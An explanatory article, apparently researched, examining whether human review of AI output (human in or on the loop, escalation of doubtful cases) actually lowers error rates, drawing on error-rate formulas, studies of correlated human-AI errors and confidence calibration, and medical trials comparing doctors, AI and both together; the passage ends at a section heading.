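# Are AI products with human oversight more reliable than fully autonomous ones?

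## What does it mean for a human to oversee an AI product?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch, check or approve what an AI system produces so that they can correct or stop it. Engineers and psychologists had studied this practice for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production before companies began to build products on large language models, programs that generate text and can also take actions such as sending a message or issuing a refund. Because these programs make mistakes, many vendors now use oversight as a selling point and promise that a person looks at the output. A product has a human in the loop if a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. In an autonomous product, the output takes effect without a person reviewing that case first.

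The promise is common in medicine. Epic (2025), a large supplier of electronic health records, assures hospitals that clinicians review generated documentation before it goes out. BJC HealthCare and the medical school of Washington University in St. Louis use Epic's tool to draft replies to patients. "There is no automation without clinician approval," says Michael Kriemelman, one of the directors responsible, in WashU's account of the project. Marianna Tessel, an executive at Intuit, which makes QuickBooks and TurboTax, told VentureBeat that combining artificial and human intelligence sometimes gives better results. Intuit's chief executive, quoted in Constellation Research's *Intuit plots AI agent expansion in August with consumption model*, said customers pay for the confidence that they can reach a human expert if the language model goes wrong.

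Professional bodies and regulators take a similar view. When the American Medical Association (AMA) announced its first AI policy, a board member said that AI and a clinician together could deliver care "in a way that outperforms what either can do alone". In June 2026 the AMA added that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. According to an American Bar Association opinion reported by LawNext (2024), lawyers should never submit AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review. The European Union's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is a more modest claim than the AMA's.

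Having a person check an AI's output makes it more reliable only if that reviewer notices a fair share of the errors (the catch rate) and seldom turns a correct output into a wrong one (a false correction). The reviewer's presence guarantees neither. Newspapers have copy editors and pharmacists check what doctors prescribe, so it seems close to common sense that two checks should beat one. Human oversight as a safeguard was among the ethical points that 21 physicians raised with Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) after a pilot of AI message drafts. But in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie*, Gurtu (2026), who runs an AI vendor himself, calls the phrase the industry's "default safety claim" and considers it closer to marketing than to engineering in most implementations.

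### One message, six arrangements

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic that she has felt sick since starting a new medication. In the system that Epic's customers use, AI reads her message, looks up the relevant parts of her record and drafts a reply. A doctor or another member of the care team then edits, sends or discards the draft.

The roles can also be reversed, so that the person decides and the AI warns. For example, a nurse writes the reply herself, and the software points out that the tablet interacts with another drug, or that a worrying symptom appears in the middle of a long message. *Never terse, always on* (Lubell, 2024) describes both uses at Ochsner Health, a New Orleans hospital group that was piloting GPT-4. In both, the nurse is susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag.

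A clinic with more messages than staff may let the AI answer on its own and escalate some cases to a person, usually those where the AI is uncertain. Intuit's products work partly this way, with the AI handling work up to a certain level and human experts handling the rest. Oversight then depends on which cases the AI escalates. If it takes the nausea for a routine side effect and answers, nobody at the clinic has reviewed that reply, even though people handle other cases.

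The AI can also answer everyone directly while a nurse monitors the replies and steps in when needed, an arrangement called "human on the loop." Alternatively, the clinic can audit a sample by having someone read fifty of the week's replies on Friday. The audit may lead to better instructions for the software, but it comes too late to change the answer the patient received on Tuesday.

Finally, the clinic may review nothing. General-purpose chatbots come close to this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that their providers warn users that the system can make mistakes and recommend that they check important information. The user becomes the reviewer, and in the example the user is the patient, who is badly placed to judge whether the advice about her tablet is right.

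A human in the loop differs from a human on the loop in what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the person in the loop as a gate and the person on the loop as a switch. With a gate, the AI's reply waits until someone acts, while with a switch it goes out by default. The two can look almost the same on a screen. If a reply goes out after ten minutes unless a nurse cancels it, she has a switch, and the reply will still go out if a colleague calls her away.

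Baum and Laux also classify human-on-the-loop oversight by when it happens. A person can monitor live, review afterwards, or set limits in advance, as Ochsner did when it wrote prompts to keep the AI from recommending medication changes. Only live monitoring can still change the reply to a particular patient, unless the clinic holds all replies until the review is over.

They use "oversight" only for a person who is prepared for the task and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risk. Requiring a person's approval is therefore not enough, since a nurse who clicks "approve" on every draft without judging it does not qualify. Careful monitoring may protect patients better than perfunctory approval. The argument is conceptual, with no trial to support it, but it matters to buyers because "human in the loop" describes a person's position in the process, not how well that person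 checks.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but is slowest; monitoring depends on vigilance, which declines over time; and reviewing only aggregate performance works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. When an AI agent takes many actions over a long task, approving each one is impossible in practice. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described the human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to the human on the loop as confidence grows, so a product's form of oversight may change after it is sold.

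### Four meanings of reliability

"Reliable" can refer to the share of replies that are wrong or to rare severe errors. A clinic may tolerate fifty clumsy replies a month but not one that tells a patient having a heart attack to rest. Some buyers care most about being able to detect a mistake and undo it in time. Others want a named person who has to explain the reply and bear the consequences.

Engineers have good reasons to keep these separate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall score, because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes recoverability and governability among its measures, and counts it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support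 and hands the case to a person. A plain accuracy score could record the same behaviour as an unanswered question.

A product can become more reliable in one sense and less reliable in another. Suppose the clinic's AI gets 30 of 1,000 replies wrong, and one of the 30 misses an emergency. A nurse who skims every draft for obvious mistakes might cut the errors to 15 and still miss the emergency. If the clinic drops her review and has the software send every message about chest pain or fainting to a doctor, the total stays near 30, but a doctor probably sees the emergency. If someone hurriedly signs each reply, neither figure changes, but the patient knows whom to hold accountable. Whether a mistake can be undone depends largely on the kind of action. A company can reverse a wrong refund that its software issued unsupervised, but a clinic can't take back a wrong message once the patient has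 acted on it, even if a doctor approved it.

Answerability is the easiest of the four to provide without improving anything else. Aalto University's course text *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority. A vendor can give a person the authority to approve outputs with very little checking of their quality. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

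Tests of the models themselves show the same unevenness. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. The recent models were more accurate and broke fewer rules, but they still often failed when repeating a task they had already solved. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. On the general-assistant tasks, the models' stated confidence had become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is a problem for any product that uses confidence to decide when to involve a human. These results come from only two benchmarks, and newer models have since appeared.

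They conclude from such results that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system, because the human using an assistant serves as a "reliability backstop". This is a more careful version of the vendors' claim. It assumes that the human catches the failures, which the experiments didn't test because they ran agents without reviewers.

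### Three baselines

To show what oversight adds, a trial needs to measure how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. If the person does better with the AI than without it, the result is called augmentation. If the two together do better than either does alone, it is called human-AI synergy. Whether the supervised product beats the autonomous one is a third question, answered by comparing the two together with the AI alone. Invented scores for three clinics show how the answers to these questions can differ.

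| Clinic | Person alone | AI alone | Both together | Augmentation | Synergy | Beats the autonomous product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | 70 | 90 | 82 | Yes | No | No |
| Strong staff | 90 | 70 | 85 | No | No | Yes |
| Different strengths | 80 | 80 | 88 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The clinic with the strong AI could truthfully advertise that its staff answer 12 more messages in 100 correctly with the tool than without it, but it would get another 8 right by sending the AI's replies unreviewed. Showing that a human and an AI together do better than the human alone therefore does not show that they do better than the AI alone, and this distinction matters more as models improve. At the clinic with strong staff, a finding of no synergy would be correct, but removing the people would still be a mistake.

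Researchers have mostly measured augmentation, meaning whether people do better with AI than without it. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, only 171 of which came with a test of the AI alone. People with AI outscored people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. Where the AI alone was also tested, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone or the AI alone. The results varied widely between experiments, and the 171 may not be typical of the rest.

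Vaccaro and colleagues also found a large gain over unaided people when the AI alone outperformed the person, but not when the person outperformed the AI. The analysis was exploratory and cannot establish a cause. Still, it suggests that a large gain over unaided people may come mostly from the AI being good, in which case it is weak evidence for keeping the human reviewer.

A human and an AI together can outperform either alone, as the AMA hopes, but this has to be demonstrated for each product. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. AI users also improved on their own scores, even on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

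The figures reported for products rarely allow these comparisons. WashU reports that clinicians answer about 95% of patient messages within half a day and that about 70% of clinicians are satisfied with the drafting tool, but neither figure measures errors. For a related tool that drafts visit notes, the vendor reports that 85% of the drafted content remains in the final note. That could mean that the drafts are good, or equally that doctors change little of what they are given, whether or not it is good.

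### Fluent errors

Reviewers can correct only the errors they notice, and language models make errors that are hard to notice. A model writes one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it computes how probable each continuation is given the text so far, then picks one. Training on a vast amount of human writing makes the result grammatical and appropriate in tone, but no built-in step checks it against the facts, so false statements read as smoothly as true ones. Many products give the model documents to work from, as Epic's does with the patient's record. This helps, but the model can still misread the documents, add claims they don't contain or leave something out.

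Older software more often fails visibly, with a crash, a blank field or an impossible date, whereas the failures that Pan and colleagues collect look like finished work. A report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Pan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it, yet no single component appears to have failed.

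Fluency also removes a cue that reviewers use. A manager who checks a junior accountant's file can look hardest where the work is untidy or hesitant. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, argues that AI output looks excellent everywhere, so the places that need scrutiny are much harder to find. This is a practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, though it fits how the models work. Jason Hill, Ochsner's clinical innovation officer, told Lubell in 2024 that the AI was more likely to invent something when the question was more complicated. Answers to complicated questions also take a person longer to check.

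Omissions are even harder to catch than errors. If the draft to the nauseous patient gives the wrong dose, the nurse can at least see the number. If it fails to ask whether she might be pregnant, or leaves out that her kidneys clear the drug slowly, every sentence in it can still be true. To find the omission, the nurse has to work out what a complete answer would contain and go back to the record, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save. Ochsner monitors verification partly by measuring the time between opening a message and sending the reply. A very short interval is a warning sign, but a long one doesn't show that anyone opened the chart.

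## When does a human check lower the error rate?

Three rates determine whether a review lowers the number of errors: the AI's error rate p, the reviewer's catch rate c and the false-correction rate f, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. After review, a share p(1 − c) of all cases is still wrong because the reviewer missed the mistake. A further share (1 − p)f is newly wrong because the reviewer spoiled a good answer. Adding them gives the residual error:

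residual error = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Without review, the error rate is p, so review lowers it only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if pc is greater than (1 − p)f.

A human check can lower or raise the error rate, as two invented examples show. Suppose a clinic's AI gets 20% of 1,000 replies wrong, and a nurse catches and fixes 60% of the errors but spoils 2% of the correct replies. She fixes 120 of the 200 wrong replies and spoils 16 of the 800 correct ones. That leaves 96 wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 9.6%. Now suppose the clinic has a better AI that gets 1% wrong, and a nurse who catches 30% of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct replies. She fixes 3 of the 10 wrong replies but spoils about 10 of the 990 correct ones, so the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

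### Why better AI makes the same reviewer less useful

Human review lowers the error rate only when the AI's error rate, p, is above f/(c + f), where c is the share of wrong replies the reviewer corrects and f is the share of correct replies the reviewer spoils. At that threshold, the errors removed, pc, equal the errors added, (1 − p)f. For a nurse who catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct replies, the threshold is about 3.2%. If the AI gets 10% of replies wrong, she lowers the error rate to 5.8%. If it gets 5% wrong, she lowers it to 3.9%. If it gets 1% wrong, she raises it to 2.4%, because she catches and spoils replies at the same rates but has fewer errors to catch and more correct replies to spoil.

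Improving the AI is likely to change both the share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, so reviewers would catch a smaller share of them. Reviewers may also trust the AI more and change less of its output, which would lower both rates. Review becomes harmful when the AI is rarely wrong but the reviewer keeps editing its output.

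When an AI is very accurate, stopping reviewers from making correct replies wrong can matter more than helping them catch more errors. For example, if the AI gets 10 of 1,000 replies wrong, reviewers might fix 30% of those errors but make 1% of the correct replies wrong. Doubling the first rate would remove three more errors, while halving the second would avoid about five.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

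Multiplying error rates gives a valid estimate of the benefit of review only if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. In that case, if the AI is wrong on 10% of cases and a person working alone is also wrong on 10%, both should be wrong on only 1%. The invented figures below show what happens to 1,000 cases if the errors overlap.

| | Independent errors | Partial overlap | Complete overlap |
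|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Only the AI wrong | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Only the person wrong | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Both right | 810 | 860 | 900 |
| AI errors the person would get right | 90% | 40% | 0% |

The AI and the person are each 90% accurate in every column, but the share of the AI's errors that the person could correct from their own knowledge ranges from 90% to zero. Even with independent errors, the error rate reaches 1% only if someone picks the right answer in all 180 cases where the two disagree. The residual-error formula still works when errors overlap, because the catch rate refers only to cases the AI gets wrong, but that rate can't be inferred from the reviewer's general accuracy.

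Human reviewers and AI models will probably make some of the same mistakes, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which teams of programmers worked independently but still made correlated mistakes. It argues that people and generative models should nevertheless fail in different ways, because they learn by different processes from different data.

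*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model and human raters got the same questions wrong. It compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the most common answer among three paid online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or whether a chatbot's message was deceptive. The model was right on 65.3% of the questions and the raters on 62.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions, but the actual figure was 22%. On the questions the model got wrong, the raters were right only 36.7% of the time. The researchers chose tasks that models find hard, so these rates are weak evidence of how any product would perform. Still, the gap between 62.5% and 36.7% shows that people's overall accuracy can be a poor predictor of how many of a model's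 errors they will catch.

On seven of the eight datasets, the raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than a second AI, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. This is consistent with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models share many errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

These raters answered without seeing what the AI had said. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) points out that the usual assumption of independence describes this idealised situation. Someone reviewing a draft, however, has already read it. When raters in Shi and colleagues' study saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with a short rationale for each, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy on the questions it got right rose by 7.3 points,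 so their overall score hardly changed. It is unclear whether the study assigned raters to conditions at random, so something other than the suggestions may explain part of the drop.

Agreement with an AI can also create false confidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who treat the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence and so count shared information twice. If a nurse and the AI both rely on the same outdated entry in a patient's record, their agreement gives her no new reason to trust the answer.

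*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that, in forecasting, the errors of GPT-5, a model from 2025, correlated with people's errors at 0.96 for questions about future events and 0.22 for the results of survey experiments. Part of the higher figure is probably unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper also proved that people who are unsure how good an AI is can still be certain to gain from its advice if the advice carries some information and the AI's errors tend to run opposite to their own. If the errors run the same way, a guaranteed gain requires a more informative AI, a less accurate person, or both, and these conditions also start to favor automation.

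### Escalating only the doubtful cases

Escalation can leave fewer errors than full review. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and flags 200 cases as doubtful, including 35 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who corrects 80% of the flagged errors leaves 7, and wrongly changing 1% of the 165 correct flagged cases adds one or two more. With the 15 errors that the AI did not flag, about 24 remain. If a reviewer instead reads all 1,000 cases, corrects half of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct cases, 34 or 35 errors remain.

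| Arrangement | Cases a person reads | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 |
| Full review, catching 50% | 1,000 | 34.5 |
| Escalation, flagged cases contain 35 errors | 200 | 23.7 |
| Escalation, flagged cases contain 15 errors | 200 | 39.9 |
| Escalation at random (10 errors expected) | 200 | 43.9 |

Part of escalation's advantage comes from assuming that reviewers read 200 suspicious cases more carefully than 1,000 mostly correct ones. If they caught 50% either way, escalation would leave about as many errors as full review, and its only benefit would be saving 800 readings. If they caught 80% even when reading everything, full review would be better, leaving 19.5 errors.

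The result also depends on how well the AI flags its own errors. If it gives most of them high confidence, so that only 15 of the 50 errors are among the 200 flagged cases, about 40 errors remain and full review is better. With these numbers, escalation beats full review only if the flagged cases contain at least 22 errors.

The underlying idea predates language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. According to the summary in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a similar rule for AI agents: escalate if the probability of being wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error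 costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever it is more than 25% likely to be wrong. If an error costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 1%.

Such a rule needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal if the probability estimates are wrong. The version for AI agents also assumes that each review carries a fixed penalty and always produces the right answer, although the reviewer may find the case just as hard as the AI did.

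Research on "learning to defer" studies how an AI can decide when to hand a case to a human expert, taking the expert's own decisions into account. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits the idea to *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017). In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag showed how an AI can use samples of an expert's decisions to learn both what to answer and when to hand over. If the expert's time is not a concern, the AI should hand over a case when the expert is more likely to be right. For example, it should keep a case that it has a 60% chance of getting right if the expert has only a 50% chance, but even at 90% it should hand the case over if the expert has a 99% chance.

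The break-even condition also applies to escalated cases, so passing them to a judge who is less accurate on them can raise the error rate. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a specialised model passed the 10% of cases on which it was least confident to a general model that was less accurate at the task. Their combined accuracy was 92.9%, against 94.1% for the specialised model alone, though the study gives no margin of error for the difference.

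### Does the AI's confidence identify its errors?

For escalation to work well, the system should rank its answers correctly, giving wrong ones lower confidence than right ones. It also helps if the confidence numbers are calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. A company can compensate for poor calibration by checking past results and moving the escalation threshold, but this doesn't fix poor ranking, because right and wrong answers are mixed together at every level of confidence.

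A model can be badly calibrated and still rank its answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate its chances of resolving open mathematical problems and then attempt 87 of them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. Still, in pairs of one resolved and one unresolved problem, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This ranking would help a company decide which cases to review first, but a company that took the estimates literally would review far too few.

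*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence on work closer to a commercial product. Sixteen AI systems answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. The same ranking measure ranged from 56% to 71% and was almost unrelated to accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but Sonnet's confidence separated right from wrong answers better. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people would need to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and the procedure found no workable threshold for it short of reviewing every case.

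No clinicians reviewed cases in that study. It assumed that a reviewer would resolve 90% of escalated cases correctly, which also capped reliability at 90%, however many cases went to a person. The calculation shows that confidence can matter as much as accuracy when a company chooses a model, but it doesn't show that real reviewers would achieve the same result.

Shi and colleagues used real human answers and got less encouraging results. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers, each time choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. Even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the person or the AI, whichever was more accurate. Confident errors were part of the problem. On unsafe household-robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that the raters got right, so a rule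 based on the model's consistency kept the wrong answer.

Newer models still make confident errors. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 41 finance questions to be answered from a folder of documents. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71% on questions that needed five linked look-ups, and Sánchez warns that confidence was not a complete guide to which answers were wrong. These accuracy figures come from only seven questions, each run three times.

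*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored the confidence of 15 models on a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions. Five models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored far better, about level with a human volunteer. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, although a quarter of the questions were deliberately unanswerable and the set does not resemble ordinary office work.

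Models also differ in how uncertain they must be before they escalate a decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight mostly small or older models on decisions such as loan approvals and found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Some models acted on their own answers even when these were little better than chance, while others escalated half their decisions even though their answers were over 90% accurate. Telling GPT-5-mini the cost of errors and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small Qwen model trained on worked examples learned to do the cost calculation but not to judge its own answers. It made almost every decision correctly when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but without that information it fell to about 84% and made up accuracy figures.

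### When some errors cost much more than others

The formula so far counts every error equally. If errors differ in severity, the comparison should use expected loss, which is the loss from each kind of error multiplied by how often it happens. Review is then worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed the losses from false corrections plus the cost of reviewing.

In an invented example, an AI approves 1,000 invoices and gets ten wrong. Nine are small mistakes that cost $20 each, and one is a fraudulent invoice for $50,000. A reviewer who costs $3 per invoice catches 30% of the small mistakes and 70% of the frauds, but wrongly holds up 1% of the valid invoices, at a cost of $20 each. The results are averages over many such batches.

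| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 16.5 |
| Loss from small mistakes and held-up invoices | $180 | $324 |
| Loss from fraud | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $3,000 |
| Total | $50,180 | $18,324 |

The reviewer raises the error rate by more than half but still saves the company almost $32,000 by catching frauds. A reviewer who found the small mistakes but missed every fraud would bring the total cost to $53,324, more than with no review. The saving would also disappear if about one in fifteen false corrections caused a $50,000 loss, for instance by sending a valid payment to the wrong account.

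Expected loss is still an average, so in addition to the reliability target, Chatrath and colleagues allow for a limit on the probability of a severe event or on the average loss in the worst cases.

Shi and colleagues' household-robot tasks show a similar trade-off in real answers. On the more clearly specified tasks, the raters refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and accepted only two that Sonnet refused. They also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted. If an unnecessary refusal is a nuisance and an unsafe action can cause a fire, the raters are worth having even where they add more errors than they remove.

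If reviewers have time for only some cases, severity should also affect which ones they read. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose ranking answers by the probability of an error, how easily a reviewer could fix it and how much harm it would do, divided by the effort of checking. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review a fifth. The combined ranking selected about 102 wrong answers that could be repaired from the available evidence, compared with about 43 for ranking by probability alone. Fixed rules, not people, decided what counted as repairable. However, the combined ranking left a larger number of severe errors unread, because many of them were hard to fix. A company that mainly fears a rare disaster would have to give severity more weight and let its reviewers block answers they cannot repair.

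## Do people assisted by AI outperform AI working alone?

On average, people assisted by AI have not outperformed AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below). So the AI helped people, but an organisation that knew whether its staff or its AI was better at the task would, on average, have got better results by using only the better one.

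These figures are values of Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. This puts studies that counted correct answers on the same scale as studies that rated quality. On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a shortfall of 2.3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score of a human-AI combination would be higher than about 41% of the stronger partner's scores, compared with 50% if the two performed equally well. Researchers conventionally call an effect of this size small.

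Results varied widely around the average, and much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following its answer. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, but their data can't confirm this.

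In more than 95% of the systems analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in products that vendors describe as having a human in the loop. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. The participants included doctors, but also students and paid online workers. The analysis excluded tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone.

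The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the task. It was negative (−0.27) for choosing among fixed options and positive (0.19) for creating something, although the second figure comes from only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) counts answering questions in a chat as a creative task, which is encouraging for products that draft messages. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a less encouraging experiment with beauty advertisements. Advertisements made entirely by AI raised click-through by 19%, while those made by experts and then edited by AI did worse than those made by experts alone. The researchers didn't test AI advertisements edited by experts, which would be closer to how most supervised products work.

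The meta-analysis covers experiments only up to June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT appeared, so few of them can have tested a modern language model. But newer technology does not seem to have closed the gap, at least in medicine.

### Doctors working with language models

Four medical studies have compared doctors alone, doctors with a language model and the model alone. In a randomised trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors ordinary access to GPT-4 to work through written cases. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused those cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 81 orthopaedic doctors with OrthoPilot, a system that looks up hospital records and medical literature. *RareLens*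 (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 doctors with a system that merges the answers of several language models to find and manage rare diseases.

The last column below shows how much of the distance between the unaided doctors and the AI the assisted doctors covered.

| System | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary access | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
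| GPT-4, customised | 75% | 82–85% | 87% | 58–83% |
| OrthoPilot | 56–65% | 73–76% | 80% | 69–74% |
| RareLens | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% | 45% |

The first row gives median scores and the next two give averages. The ranges cover two ways of working with the customised GPT-4 and three levels of seniority among the orthopaedic doctors. The RareLens row gives the share of rare-disease cases handled correctly from start to finish.

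Assisted doctors did not outscore the AI alone in any of the four studies, but they came much closer in some than in others. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the way their system worked with the doctor, since GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials. That is plausible, but the doctors also differed in that about a third of those in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

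The later trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025. It gave 70 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing who had written it. One group of doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, then revised their answers after seeing the analysis, and their initial answers provided the score for doctors working alone. The two groups' final scores did not differ statistically significantly from each other or from the AI's score.

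This does not show that the assisted doctors were as good as the AI. The AI's score is based on only 30 answers, five for each case, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, which appears to be the rounded median. The average of 87% is the fairer comparison because the doctors' scores are also averages.

The AI reduced the number of very low scores, which may matter more to patients than the average score. Among doctors who answered before consulting it, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

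RareLens has low scores because a case counted as a success only if every step was right, from suspecting a rare disease through diagnosis and treatment to predicting how the patient would fare. Someone who gets each of five independent steps right 80% of the time gets all five right in only 33% of cases. The results are clearer for the first step alone, where RareLens flagged 78% of the rare diseases, assisted doctors 57% and unaided doctors 37%. The assisted doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the system's output. After seeing it, they corrected about half of their wrong answers at this step and changed 7% of their right answers to wrong ones. The system therefore helped them a great deal, but they still rejected much of its good advice.

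In the orthopaedic study, doctors with one to nine years of experience scored 72.7% with OrthoPilot, while unaided doctors with at least 25 years of experience scored 65.4%. The less experienced doctors would have scored higher still if they had adopted OrthoPilot's answers unchanged.

All four studies used prepared cases, which suit a language model. OrthoPilot also benefited because Li and colleagues developed it on records from the Shanghai hospital that supplied the test cases. Its diagnostic accuracy was 82% on that hospital's benchmark but about 73% at 60 other hospitals, where no doctors took the test for comparison. The assisted doctors had an advantage too, because they had seen the same cases without AI a month earlier.

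Pooling the medical evidence does not yet give a firm answer. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified, but could combine only two on diagnostic accuracy. In those two, clinicians with AI did 1.59 times as well as those without, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so AI could have made them much worse or much better. Combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, also from two studies, rose by 4.9 percentage points, but the likely result of a new study ranged from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Where studies had also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always beat it.

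### A court study in which the person kept up

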